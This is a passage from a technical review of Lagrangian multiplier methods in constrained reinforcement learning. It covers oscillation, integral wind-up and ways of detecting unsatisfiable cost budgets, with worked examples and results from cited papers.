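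The threshold can be high. If a shortcut gains one unit of reward for an extra cost of 0.001, the agent keeps using it until λ reaches 1,000. There may also be no threshold when actions are continuous, as in the continuous-action problem, where the best response approaches zero but never reaches it. Neither case does much harm because the excess cost is small. The shortcut adds only 0.001, and the agent in the continuous-action problem exceeds the lowest cost by only 0.00003 at λ = 50.

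### How a learning agent loses the reward

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, divide the penalised objective by 1 + λ to keep the size of policy updates steady:

(J_R − λJ_C) / (1 + λ).

The reward's share of this objective is 1/(1 + λ), which is half at λ = 1 and about 2 per cent at λ = 50. The rescaling would not affect an ideal agent, because it doesn't change which policy maximises the objective. But a learning agent may be unable to distinguish the remaining 2 per cent from errors in the cost estimate.

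Suppose two of the drone's routes, A and B, both cross houses for two minutes, and A earns one more unit of reward. An agent that knows the true costs picks A at any λ, but a learning agent has to estimate the difference in cost (A's minus B's) from its flights. If that estimate has a normally distributed error e with standard deviation 0.1, A's estimated penalised score exceeds B's by 1 − λe, so the agent picks B whenever e is greater than 1/λ.

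| λ | Reward's share of the objective | Chance of picking the worse route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | practically zero |
| 5 | 17% | 2% |
| 10 | 9% | 16% |
| 50 | 2% | 42% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 49% |

To keep the chance of a mistake constant, the standard deviation must shrink in proportion to 1/λ, so the number of flights must grow in proportion to λ². Going from λ = 5 to λ = 50 takes a hundred times as much data. More data may not help if the error is systematic. Many agents get their cost estimates from a critic, a network that predicts the future reward or cost of an action. If the critic overestimates the cost of route A by 0.05, the error in the score at λ = 50 is 2.5, and the agent picks B every time.

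A large λ does little damage where the actions clearly differ in cost. In the risky-action problem at λ = 50, the cautious action leads by 149, and an error of 0.1 in the cost shifts that lead by only 5. The damage occurs when actions have nearly equal cost and the choice between them should depend on reward. The cost curve may look normal while the agent loses reward it could have gained without incurring more cost.

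Whether a given λ is too large depends on the units of reward and cost. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies the optimal λ by 10. Stooke and colleagues therefore also multiply the cost gradient b by |g|/|b|, where g is the reward gradient, so that both have equal influence at λ = 1. They tested this on a simple navigation task with rewards scaled up and down by a factor of 10, and the training curves became nearly identical. However, the correction could backfire when no policy can meet the budget. Where cost levels off near its minimum, the true cost gradient is close to zero, and the estimate of b is mostly noise. The correction scales that noise up to the size of the reward gradient, and at λ = 50 the update weights it 50 times as heavily as the reward gradient.

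In the fixed-penalty runs of Achiam and colleagues, a four-legged robot earned no reward at a penalty weight of 5. This looks like a failure of learning rather than the right response to a heavy penalty. Their task, Ant-Circle, rewards circling at any radius, though far more at radius 10, and imposes a cost only outside a strip 6 units wide. A robot circling the centre at radius 2 would earn reward at every step and never leave the strip, so the ideal policy earns some reward at any penalty weight. The robots were trained with TRPO, which confines each update to a trust region, so the penalty can't have made the updates too large, but could only have turned them in the wrong direction. The penalised cost also included a learned prediction of leaving the strip, and errors in that prediction may have contributed. Achiam and colleagues also tried a weight of 50, but discuss only the results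 for 1 and 5. Their own method met the budget, so these runs are evidence about heavy penalties, not about impossible budgets.

The same limitation applies to Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the PPO-Lagrangian study described above. They trained agents at 25 fixed values of λ, with ten runs for each value. On all four navigation tasks, the return fell once λ passed the point where the cost reached the limit of 25. Much of that fall reflects the usual tradeoff between return and safety, but a result from their speed-limited running tasks is harder to explain that way. With a fixed λ chosen for a cost limit of 25, the simulated Ant robot had an average return of −2,602 and an average cost of 0.52. With a PID-controlled λ, it reached a return of 3,332 at a cost of 18.60, still well within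 the limit. The standard deviation across the fixed-λ runs was almost 6,700, so a few collapsed runs probably account for most of the difference.

On two of the navigation tasks, Button and Push, agents with an automatically updated λ did better than agents trained at the best fixed value. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to very different learning trajectories. Plausibly, an agent can learn the task while λ is low and keep the skill when λ rises. When no policy can meet the budget, λ keeps rising, so it is low only at the start of training.

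### Updates that become too large

Plain gradient ascent changes the policy parameters by α(g − λb), where α is the step size, and has no trust region to limit the change, so the steps get longer as λ grows. Stooke and colleagues say they divide by 1 + λ because a large λ can otherwise change the parameters so much in one update that learning becomes unstable.

A small change to the continuous-action problem makes the effect visible. Let a range from −1 to 1, with the same reward a and cost 2 + 3a², and set the budget at 1, which no action can meet. The policy update is

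a ← a + α(1 − 6λa).

At a fixed λ, this multiplies the distance between a and the best response by 1 − 6αλ. Once λ exceeds 1/(3α), that factor is below −1, so every small error changes sign and grows. For α = 0.01 the limit is about 33, which λ passes after about 660 updates when η = 0.05. At λ = 50 the factor is −2, and the action eventually alternates between −1 and 1, the two actions with the highest cost. The violation is then 4 instead of 1, so λ rises four times as fast. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ keeps the factor from falling below 0.94, and the action approaches the best response smoothly.

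A growing λ can also cause problems for the critic. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) describes this for robots. Its method minimises control effort while requiring a minimum reward, so λ multiplies the reward instead of the cost. Early in training the robot can't yet do the task, so the reward stays below the minimum and λ may grow very large. The values that the critic has to predict grow with it, and large swings in these values can destabilise the network that chooses the actions. The remedy is again to divide by 1 + λ. λ can come down later because the robots do learn to reach the minimum. If no policy could reach it, the undivided values would keep growing throughout training.

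Bohez and colleagues also use a network that assigns a separate λ to each state, and they note that a fixed minimum might be impossible to meet in some states, for instance while a pendulum is swinging up. λ would keep rising in those states. The network is meant to give similar multipliers to nearby states, so λ could also become too large in states where the robot can meet the minimum.

### Oscillation

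The multiplier λ lags behind the cost. It rises for as long as the cost exceeds the budget, so it peaks when the cost has just come back down to the budget. The penalty is then at its heaviest and pushes the cost well below the budget, λ falls, and the cycle starts again. Stooke and colleagues recorded this pattern in a 12-jointed four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200, where λ trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Control engineers would call the usual update integral control, because it sets the control signal from the accumulated error. A quarter-cycle lag is typical of a poorly tuned integral controller.

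Incompatible budgets can keep such a cycle going indefinitely. Suppose an agent takes action A with probability p and action B otherwise. One budget, with multiplier λ_A, requires p ≤ 0.3. The other, with multiplier λ_B, requires 1 − p ≤ 0.3. Ignoring reward, the agent alternates between p = 0 and p = 1, as in the coin-tossing example. At p = 1 the update adds 0.7η to λ_A and subtracts 0.3η from λ_B, and at p = 0 it does the reverse, so both multipliers rise by 0.2η per update on average.

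The average of these policies is p = 0.5, which exceeds each budget by 0.2, and no other policy has a smaller worst violation. But each policy the agent uses during training exceeds one of the budgets by 0.7, so anyone who stops training and deploys the latest network gets one of the two worst policies. Deploying the average would mean storing both policies and picking one at random for each episode. Adding a reward doesn't prevent the flipping. If action A earns 1, the agent chooses it until λ_A exceeds λ_B by 1, then starts flipping as before, with the same average.

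A policy can flip like this even when the budgets are satisfiable. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues give an example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, while spending as much time as possible at a point between them. Choosing at random between the available moves solves the problem, but no fixed pair of multipliers makes an agent learn that policy. They prove that the agent's behaviour over time still meets the requirements if the multipliers keep changing while it acts. They therefore train a policy that takes the multipliers as an input, and keep updating them after deployment. The proof assumes Slater's condition. If no policy could meet the requirements, the multipliers would eventually leave any bounded range used in training, and the policy would receive inputs unlike those it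 was trained on.

Policies that learn gradually swing back and forth instead of flipping. If p follows the gradient with a step size of 0.01, η is 0.05 and both multipliers start at 1, one cycle takes about 200 updates. A policy that starts at p = 0.8 keeps swinging between 0.8 and 0.2. After 1,000 updates each multiplier has risen by about 10, but p's movement depends only on the difference between them, which has never exceeded 1.

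Stooke and colleagues explain the swings with an analysis that Platt and Barr published in 1988. The parameters and the multiplier together behave like a weight on a spring, with friction that depends on the curvature of the reward and on λ times the curvature of the cost. In the two-budget example everything is a straight line in p, so there is no friction. To supply some, Stooke and colleagues set the multiplier with a PID rule:

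λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here I is the accumulated violation, which the rule keeps at or above zero, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost has fallen. The K_P term reacts to the current violation and always adds damping. In the two-budget example with K_I = 0.05 and K_P = 1, the oscillation shrinks to about 5 per cent of its original size within 300 updates, and the policy settles at p = 0.5. Both multipliers still diverge, rising by 0.01 per update as before.

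In their experiments with cost limits from 50 to 200, the four-legged robot's costs oscillated with K_I = 0.01 alone. Adding K_P = 1 damped the oscillation. A larger K_I also removed it but reduced the return. At K_I = 0.1, the weight on the cost, λ/(1 + λ), jumped back and forth between its extremes. With the K_P term, the weight stayed fairly steady, and the agent could learn from the reward at every update. Policies could meet these budgets too, so the lower returns came from an unstable multiplier.

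PID control needs careful tuning. The PID setting that overshot a cost limit of 10 on the Goal task in Spoor and colleagues' experiments also overshot a limit of 25, with an average cost of 30.84, compared with 25.52 for the plain rule. Primal-dual methods are still often criticised for oscillating, for example in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to delay and sensitivity to settings, in PID methods as well as the plain rule. It uses a controller designed to reject disturbances and reports up to 74 per cent fewer violations. A better controller can bring the cost to the budget faster and more smoothly, but only if some policy can meet the budget.

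*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) includes an experiment with conflicting constraints. A simulated car learns to copy demonstrations, under a cap on total acceleration and a requirement to brake hard enough to stop before a pedestrian. When the pedestrian appears late, the car can't satisfy both constraints.

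The demonstrations ended in collisions 18 per cent of the time. With the acceleration cap alone, the trained car collided 31 per cent of the time, because it couldn't brake hard enough. With equal penalties on both constraints, it collided 14 per cent of the time and broke each constraint less than the demonstrations did, but didn't fully meet either. That compromise resembles p = 0.5 in the two-budget example. The training method was an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty on the violation. Stooke and colleagues say such a penalty has a damping effect similar to that of the K_P term, so the experiment doesn't show how the plain multiplier update would have behaved. Copying demonstrations is also an easier problem than learning from reward.

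### Wind-up

λ can stay large even after the budget is loosened enough for a policy to meet it. In the risky-action problem, λ is 50.3 after 1,000 updates with a budget of 1. If the budget is then raised to 2.5, the cautious action is 0.5 under budget, so each update lowers λ by 0.025. The agent doesn't try the risky action again until λ drops below 1/3, about 2,000 updates later. Until then it earns nothing, although the best policy within the new budget earns 1/6.

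A different step size would not shorten the wait, because η scales the rise and the fall equally. If λ rises for k updates with a violation of v, and the policy is then under budget by ξ, λ takes about kv/ξ updates to fall back. Loosening the budget to 2.1 instead of 2.5 would lengthen the recovery to 10,000 updates.

Control engineers call this integral wind-up. A heater running at full power in a room with an open window may never reach the set temperature, so the controller's accumulated error keeps growing. After someone closes the window, the room overheats because the heater stays on until enough error of the opposite sign has built up. In reinforcement learning, this can happen even if the budget stays the same. If untrained policies exceed a satisfiable budget by 2 on average for 500 updates, and later policies come in under it by 0.5, λ takes about 2,000 updates to return to its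 starting value.

Achiam and colleagues produced a similar situation by starting the multiplier at 1,000 in two simple tasks, Point-Circle and Point-Gather. The agents stayed within budget, but the high start could substantially reduce their return. λ could fall only slowly because costs can't be negative, which means one update can lower it by at most ηd, the multiplier's learning rate times the budget. With η = 0.01, that is 0.05 for Point-Circle, which had a budget of 5, and 0.001 for Point-Gather, which had a budget of 0.1. Reaching zero would take at least 20,000 updates in Point-Circle and a million in Point-Gather, with 50,000 simulation steps per update. The agents used trust-region updates, so the loss of return can't have come from steps that were too long.

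Starting the multiplier at zero also has a drawback. In Ant-Circle, the same primal-dual method roughly kept to the budget until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. The cost then spiked because the update could not raise the multiplier fast enough to restrain the robot.

The PID rule does little to limit wind-up, because its integral I cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. With K_I = 0.05 and K_P = 1 in the risky-action problem, I is 1,003 after 1,000 updates, and λ is about 51. Loosening the budget to 2.5 changes the K_P term at once, from 1 to −0.5, but the K_I term still contributes about 50. The agent returns to the risky action after about 1,970 updates instead of 2,000. K_P would have to be about 100 for the agent to return immediately.

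The policy can also wind up. So far the agent has switched actions as soon as λ allowed it, but a network's parameters change gradually. Suppose p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and the agent trains θ by gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1, starting from p = 0.5. After 1,000 updates with a budget of 1, λ is about 52 and the agent takes the risky action only once in 8,000 tries. During the 2,000 or so updates that λ takes to unwind, the penalty keeps pushing θ in the same direction, and the frequency falls to about one in 24,000.

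At that point the gradient for θ is tiny, because it is proportional to p(1 − p). Even with λ back at zero, the agent needs roughly 240,000 more updates before it takes the risky action with any regularity. If it learns from samples, it will also rarely try that action and discover that it is rewarded. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ shortens this phase to under 10,000 updates, which is still several times longer than λ takes to recover.

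## Telling an unsatisfiable budget from slow learning

Early in training, slow learning and an impossible budget look similar. In both cases, the agent's cost is above the budget, λ rises at every update, and the reward falls as the penalty comes to dominate the objective. The training curves differ later, but even then they show only that the agent has stopped lowering its cost. Proving that no policy can meet the budget requires other tests, and most of them can prove either that the budget can be met or that it can't, but not both.

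### Comparing the traces

Suppose two versions of the risky-action problem both have a budget of 2.5. In the first, the cautious action costs 2, so the budget is satisfiable. In the second, wear on the machine has raised that cost to 2.7, so the minimum violation is 0.2. The agent starts with the risky action, and each update closes 0.5 per cent of the gap between the agent's current cost and the cautious action's cost. λ starts at 1, which already makes the cautious action the best response in both versions, and η is 0.05.

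| Updates | Cost, satisfiable | λ, satisfiable | Cost, unsatisfiable | λ, unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 1.0 | 5.00 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.82 | 10.3 | 4.09 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 3.10 | 15.0 | 3.54 | 17.6 |
| 400 | 2.40 | 17.0 | 3.01 | 24.9 |
| 600 | 2.15 | 14.5 | 2.81 | 28.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.02 | 5.8 | 2.72 | 33.8 |

During the first 200 updates, one noisy run isn't enough to tell which version the agent is in. After that, the increments of λ differ. In the satisfiable version, they shrink to zero at about update 357 and then turn negative, because the cautious action is under budget. In the unsatisfiable version, they level off at η times the minimum violation, here 0.01.

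The increments in λ are a better guide than λ itself, because λ can grow forever while its increments shrink to zero when the budget exactly equals the lowest achievable cost. If λ doesn't hit zero during n updates, its rise over those updates divided by ηn is the average violation. A designer can check whether this average approaches zero or levels off above it.

Noise in the cost measurements makes it take longer to tell an unsatisfiable budget from slow learning. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 2, an average over n updates has a standard error of 2/√n. A violation of 0.2 is then two standard errors from zero only after 400 updates, counted from the point where the policy stops improving. Adam raises λ by roughly the same amount for a small steady violation as for a large one, so the growth of λ doesn't show the size of the violation, and the designer has to look at the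 recorded costs.

A stuck policy is a more serious problem because it can produce the same multiplier trace as an unsatisfiable budget. In the earlier two-valley example, some policy meets the budget, but the multiplier's increments settle at 0.5η, as they would if the minimum violation were 0.5. No analysis of the trace can separate these cases.

Yang and colleagues call a state infeasible if no policy satisfies the constraint from there, and call a policy infeasible in a state if that particular policy fails to satisfy it. A training curve is evidence only about the policies the agent has tried. A long violation is weak evidence even that learning has plateaued. Andrews and colleagues cite a method for learning from demonstrations under a minimum-return constraint. Its designers warned that the constraint may go unmet for a long time and make learning unstable. Whether that constraint can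 be met depends on the chosen minimum and on a value estimate that keeps changing during training.

### Training on cost alone

The simplest direct test is to drop the reward and train the agent only to lower its cost. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, with no multiplier to oscillate or wind up. If the resulting policy is within budget, the budget is satisfiable.

The designer should measure the final cost on fresh episodes, because the lowest of many noisy measurements made during training is probably below the true cost. With a standard deviation of 2 per episode, 100 fresh episodes give a standard error of 0.2. A measured cost of 2.1 is then two standard errors below a budget of 2.5.

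*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives a more careful version of this check for constraints that instead limit the probability that total cost exceeds a budget. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from samples and puts a confidence set around each estimate. It then works backwards through the episode, at each step using the transition probabilities in the set that make a violation most likely. If the resulting probability is within the limit, the policy is feasible. This guarantee holds with high probability for every policy in the class at once, so a designer can check many candidates against the same samples. A policy that fails the check may still be feasible, because the calculation deliberately overestimates its risk.

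A budget may be satisfiable even if training on cost alone fails to meet it. The agent may be stuck in a local minimum, the network may be too small, the training may be too short, or the agent may never have encountered the transition that makes low cost possible. If a safe route appears in one of every 10,000 attempts on average, an agent needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

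*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that a similar difficulty arises in a related task, certifying that a given policy reaches its goal with probability 1. In the paper's hard example, progress towards the goal depends on a single transition, and no learner can produce a correct certificate before observing it. The paper concludes that no algorithm can learn such certificates efficiently and with high probability from samples alone in general finite problems.

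The lowest cost reached in a failed run is still useful because it is a budget that can be met. If a run with a budget of 2.5 gets no lower than 2.7, the designer knows that 2.7 is achievable, but not whether 2.5 is.

With several budgets, training on each cost separately can't show whether one policy can meet them all. In the coin-tossing example, an agent can bring either cost to zero if it ignores the other, but no policy meets both budgets of 0.9. The designer has to train on all the violations together, for example by running the primal-dual method with the reward set to zero and measuring the average of the policies it visits.

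### When the model is known

If the state space is small and the transition probabilities P are known, a linear program settles the question both ways. Its unknowns are the occupancy frequencies μ(s, a), and ρ(s) is the probability of starting in state s:

minimise Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a)

subject to Σ_a μ(s′, a) = ρ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a) for every s′, and μ ≥ 0.

The equations require that the agent visit each state exactly as often as it starts or arrives there, with later visits discounted. Subtracting the budget d from the minimum cost gives the smallest possible violation. With several budgets, the program instead minimises a number t such that no cost exceeds its budget by more than t. In the coin-tossing example with budgets of 0.9, the minimum t is 0.1.

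Solving the program also produces a proof that a reader can check without solving anything. Suppose a function W assigns a number to each state such that, for every state and action,

W(s) ≤ c(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) W(s′).

Applying the inequality repeatedly along an episode shows that no policy has an expected cost below W(s) from state s. If the average of W over the starting states is above d, the budget is unsatisfiable. With several budgets, c is a weighted sum of the costs and d is the sum of the budgets with the same weights. In the coin-tossing example with equal weights of 1, each step costs 1 in total whatever the agent does. W = 2 satisfies the inequality because 1 + ½ × 2 = 2. This is above the combined budget of 1.8, so the budgets can't all be met.

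The algorithm in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* relies on a similar bound when it outputs "infeasible". For each possible return, it computes a lower bound on the cost of achieving that return. If all these bounds exceed the budget, no deterministic policy can meet it.

When the model has to be estimated, a designer could reverse the pessimistic calculation described above by assuming the most favourable transition probabilities in each confidence set. If the lowest cost under that assumption is still above the budget, no policy can meet the budget, unless the true probabilities lie outside the sets. The test requires enough samples of every action in every state, including actions that a sensible agent would avoid.

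A learner needs more data when the best policy can meet the budget by only a small margin. For policies that must strictly meet a limit on long-run average cost, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same inverse-square dependence on this margin as Buckley and colleagues. Its algorithm also needs sixteen times as many multiplier updates when the margin halves. A barely satisfiable budget can therefore look unsatisfiable for most of a training run.

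### The dual test

The dual function D(λ), the highest value of the Lagrangian at a given λ, offers a test that a designer can apply during training. For a policy within budget, J_C(π) − d is zero or negative, so the penalty term cannot lower its score. Its Lagrangian is then at least J_R(π), which is at least R_min, the lowest return that any policy can have. If such a policy exists, it follows that

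D(λ) ≥ R_min for every λ ≥ 0.

A single value of λ with D(λ) < R_min therefore proves that no policy meets the budget. In the risky-action problem with a budget of 1, R_min is 0 and D(λ) is 1 − 4λ up to λ = 1/3, so D falls below 0 once λ passes 1/4. In the earlier simulation, this happens at the second update, when λ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, long before λ looks unusually large.

Since D(λ) is at most R_max − λv, where v is the minimum violation, the test succeeds at the latest when λ exceeds (R_max − R_min)/v. The designer can evaluate D at any λ without waiting for training to reach it. At very large λ, the reward hardly matters, and the test amounts to comparing the lowest achievable cost with the budget. A more demanding version replaces R_min with the lowest return that would make the agent useful.

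The dual function D is the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies, but training gives only the current policy's Lagrangian, which can be much lower. After 100 updates in the satisfiable run in the table, the agent takes the risky action with probability 0.61, exceeds the budget by 1.32 and has λ = 10.3. Its Lagrangian is about −13, well below R_min = 0, but the true D(10.3) is about 5.2, which the cautious policy achieves. A designer who took −13 as the value of D(10.3) would wrongly conclude that no policy can meet the budget.

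A valid test needs an upper bound on D, and training normally produces lower bounds. If the model is known, a function like W gives the upper bound. A learned critic can approximate such a function, but the inequality has to hold for every state and action, and sampled transitions cover only some of them.

Some simpler learners have a guaranteed limit on how far they are from the best choice, which is enough to test both whether the constraints can be met and whether they can't. Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback*, study one-step decisions in which a learner picks an action with n coordinates and sees a noisy score for each constraint. The underlying scores are unknown linear functions of the action. The signal level Γ is the highest value that any action can achieve for its worst score. If Γ is positive, some action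 meets every constraint with room to spare. If Γ is negative, every action violates at least one constraint, and the size of Γ is the smallest possible worst violation.

With one constraint, the learner runs an algorithm whose regret, its total shortfall compared with always choosing the best action, grows no faster than about n√t over t rounds. The average score then differs from Γ by at most about n/√t, apart from noise that shrinks at the same rate, so the sign of Γ becomes clear after roughly n²/Γ² rounds. For several constraints, Gangrade and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which an opponent picks the constraint, and the number of samples needed hardly rises with the number of constraints. They also prove that any reliable test needs at least about n/Γ² samples on some feasible problems.

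Establishing feasibility often takes less data than finding the best action. In one example of hiring crowd workers under a quality requirement, feasibility depends on how good the best workers are, but the most productive plan also uses workers who barely qualify, and checking them takes longer. Showing that a constraint is unsatisfiable can take much more data than showing that it is satisfiable. Suppose a learner has ten unrelated actions, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a very small allowed error rate. If one action meets the constraint by 0.2, the known lower bound on the number of samples depends only on that action. If all ten miss it by 0.2, the bound is ten times as high, because the learner has to rule out every action.

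Policy-gradient training of a neural network usually has no such regret guarantee, so another policy might achieve a lower cost even after the average cost in training plateaus.

### Infeasibility detection in linear programming

Linear programming software faces the same question and answers it from the growth of the multipliers. Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming*, analyse a method known as PDHG. To minimise q·x subject to Ax = h and x ≥ 0, it keeps a multiplier y for each equation and alternates two steps:

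x_new = max(0, x − η(q − Aᵀy)),

y_new = y + σ(h − A(2x_new − x)).

The primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG) resembles primal-dual training, except that it updates the multiplier using the violation at 2x_new − x, a point slightly beyond x_new. *First-Order Methods for Linear Programming* (Lu, 2024) applies both methods to a problem with one variable, one multiplier and a unique solution. Plain gradient steps spiral away from the solution, while PDHG converges to it. Diverging multipliers under the plain method are therefore not evidence of infeasibility.

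Applegate and colleagues' analysis of the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG) includes an example with the constraints x₀ + 2x₁ ≤ 2, 3x₀ + x₁ ≤ 2 and x₀ + x₁ ≥ β. Adding two-fifths of the first constraint to one-fifth of the second gives x₀ + x₁ ≤ 1.2. The constraints are therefore compatible when β = 1, and both x and the multipliers converge. When β = 2 the constraints are incompatible. If the objective is to minimise x₀ + x₁, x still converges, but the multipliers grow in proportion to the number of iterations. Similarly, an ideal agent with an impossible budget settles on a policy while λ grows.

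The weights 2/5 and 1/5, together with 1 for the third constraint, form a Farkas certificate, a weighted sum of the constraints that no x can satisfy. PDHG can recover such weights from the way its iterates diverge. Let z stand for x and y together. The analysis considers three sequences:

- the differences z_{k+1} − z_k
- the normalised iterates z_k/k
- the normalised averages, which are 2/(k + 1) times the mean of the first k iterates

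All three converge to the same vector, the infimal displacement vector, which is the smallest change that one PDHG step can make from any point. It is zero if the problem has a solution. If the constraints are incompatible, its multiplier part is a certificate of infeasibility. In the risky-action problem with a budget of 1, the corresponding difference for λ after 1,000 ordinary updates is 0.05, and λ/1,000 is 0.0503. Dividing by η gives 1 and 1.006, compared with a minimum violation of 1.

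The error of the last two sequences shrinks at least as fast as 1/k. The differences are only guaranteed to converge at a rate of 1/√k in general, but in well-behaved problems they eventually converge exponentially fast. Applegate and colleagues found that neither approach was always quicker and recommend using all three sequences. According to Lu, the solver PDLP periodically checks whether the differences or the normalised iterates provide a certificate. Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, also list infeasibility detection among the features of PDLP's GPU version.

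The verdict is reliable because the solver checks each candidate vector against the conditions for a certificate of infeasibility. If the conditions hold within numerical tolerance, the problem is infeasible, even if the iterates were still far from converging.

### What carries over to policy learning

A CMDP with a known model is a linear program in the occupancy frequencies, so all of this applies to it directly. A certificate then consists of weights on the budgets and a function like W.

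Normalised multipliers remain useful when the agent finds the best response at every update but uses the plain update for λ. In the coin-tossing example with budgets of 0.9, the differences never converge, because each multiplier keeps rising and falling in turn. But after 1,000 updates the multipliers are 100η and 100.9η, and dividing them by 1,000η gives 0.100 and 0.101. These values are close to the smallest shift that makes the budgets satisfiable, which defines the closest feasible problem. They also give the budgets nearly equal weights, as in the certificate W = 2.

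Sampling noise is a manageable complication. It prevents the differences from converging, but its effect on λ/(ηk) shrinks as 1/√k.

The larger obstacle is that policy networks are not convex. The convergence theory for PDHG requires a nonexpansive update, meaning that two runs from different starting points never move further apart, but two neural networks with nearly equal starting weights can end up in different valleys. In the two-valley example, λ/(ηk) converges to 0.5 even though the budget is satisfiable.

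A linear programming solver can also verify a certificate of infeasibility by multiplying a matrix by a vector, but verifying one for a large unknown environment requires bounding the cost of every policy. *Constrained, Global Optimization of Functions with Lipschitz Continuous Gradients* (2020) shows how much effort this kind of bound can take for non-convex functions. Its algorithm uses a limit on how quickly the gradient can change, so each evaluation also rules out low values nearby. In one test, the constraint required a function of two variables to be at most 0, which was impossible because its minimum is positive. The algorithm used up its computational budget after 58 seconds, having proved only that the function is always above −0.32. A policy network has thousands of parameters or more, and usually no known limit of this kind.

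### A multiplier for every state

A budget averaged over starting states can hide states from which no policy is safe. The Feasible Actor-Critic method of Ma and colleagues looks for such states by giving each state a constraint of its own. The expected cost from state s must not exceed d, and a neural network outputs the multiplier λ(s) for that constraint. The policy maximises return minus λ(s) times the violation, averaged over states. The multiplier network follows the gradient

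(Q_C(s, a) − d) ∇λ(s),

where Q_C is a critic's estimate of future cost and the gradient is taken with respect to the network's weights.

A multiplier of zero is meant to mark a state where the constraint has room to spare, and a positive finite one a state where the cost exactly equals the budget. Ma and colleagues prove that λ(s) goes to infinity in infeasible states. Their proof applies the reasoning for a single budget to each state. In an infeasible state the violation is always positive, so λ(s) keeps rising.

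This works if each state has its own multiplier and the violation does not fade to zero. The argument is weaker for a network, because all states share weights. In an extreme case, the network can output only one number for all states. If one state in ten is over budget by 1 under every policy, and the agent is under budget by 0.5 in the other nine, the average violation is −0.35, so λ falls to zero everywhere, including in the infeasible state. Realistic networks are far more flexible, but updates for safe states can still lower λ(s) in a similar unsafe state.

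The experiments used two Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated robot reaches targets or presses buttons while avoiding obstacles. The limit was 10 per cent unsafe steps, or a discounted budget of d = 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Returns and unsafe steps in the table are averages over five runs, and the last column counts episodes over the limit in 100 tests. CPO is the constrained policy optimization method of Achiam and colleagues.

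| Task | Method | Return | Unsafe steps | Episodes over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | Feasible Actor-Critic | 17.08 | 6.4% | 3 |
| Point-Button | CPO | 25.67 | 13.2% | 73 |
| Point-Button | TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.76 | 10.5% | 52 |
| Point-Button | PPO-Lagrangian | 20.48 | 11.1% | 66 |
| Car-Goal | Feasible Actor-Critic | 7.51 | 6.1% | 8 |
| Car-Goal | CPO | 18.62 | 16.7% | 77 |
| Car-Goal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.49 | 12.3% | 69 |
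| Car-Goal | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.99 | 9.8% | 47 |

Feasible Actor-Critic broke the limit in far fewer episodes but earned less reward. Its stricter goal explains part of the difference. On Car-Goal, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average but exceeded it in 47 episodes, which an averaged budget permits. In a separate test on three walking robots with a speed limit of 1.5, Feasible Actor-Critic stayed within the limit and earned the highest return on all three. On Ant, it earned 2,121, against 2,017 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

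These results support the method as a way to train safer policies. The evidence that λ(s) identifies infeasible states is much weaker, with only one episode from each Safety Gym task. In the Point-Button episode, λ(s) was above the threshold for "infinite" while moving blocks obstructed the robot, which turned and waited. λ(s) dropped once the blocks had moved on and reached zero as the robot approached its target over open ground. The pattern is plausible, but nobody knows which states in that task are truly infeasible, so the error rate can't be measured. The emergency-braking task has an exact boundary between feasible and infeasible states that could be used to measure it, but Ma and colleagues used that boundary to show the failings of a policy trained with a single multiplier.

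Multipliers stay finite in a finite run, so the method needs a threshold. Ma and colleagues set it at 2, the average size of the reward gradient divided by that of the cost gradient, because these gradients balance at an optimal finite multiplier. They call the threshold heuristic and list a more accurate criterion as future work. A feasible state may need a multiplier well above this average ratio. Slow learning can also push a multiplier past the threshold, as in the satisfiable run in the table of traces, where λ reached 17. Conversely, with plain gradient ascent and separate multipliers, a state with a minimum violation of 0.1 takes a hundred times as many updates to reach any threshold as one with a minimum violation of 10.

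The multiplier network starts learning only when the estimated cost has come close to the limit. This reduces the first kind of error because λ(s) doesn't accumulate the large violations of an untrained policy.

Ma and colleagues argue that the multiplier λ(s) can distinguish an infeasible state from a policy that needs improvement, whereas a cost critic's estimate above the budget might mean either. It can do so partly, because it accumulates past violations and so separates lasting problems from brief ones. But a policy stuck in a poor local optimum also keeps violating the budget, so λ(s) can keep growing even in a state where another policy would meet it.

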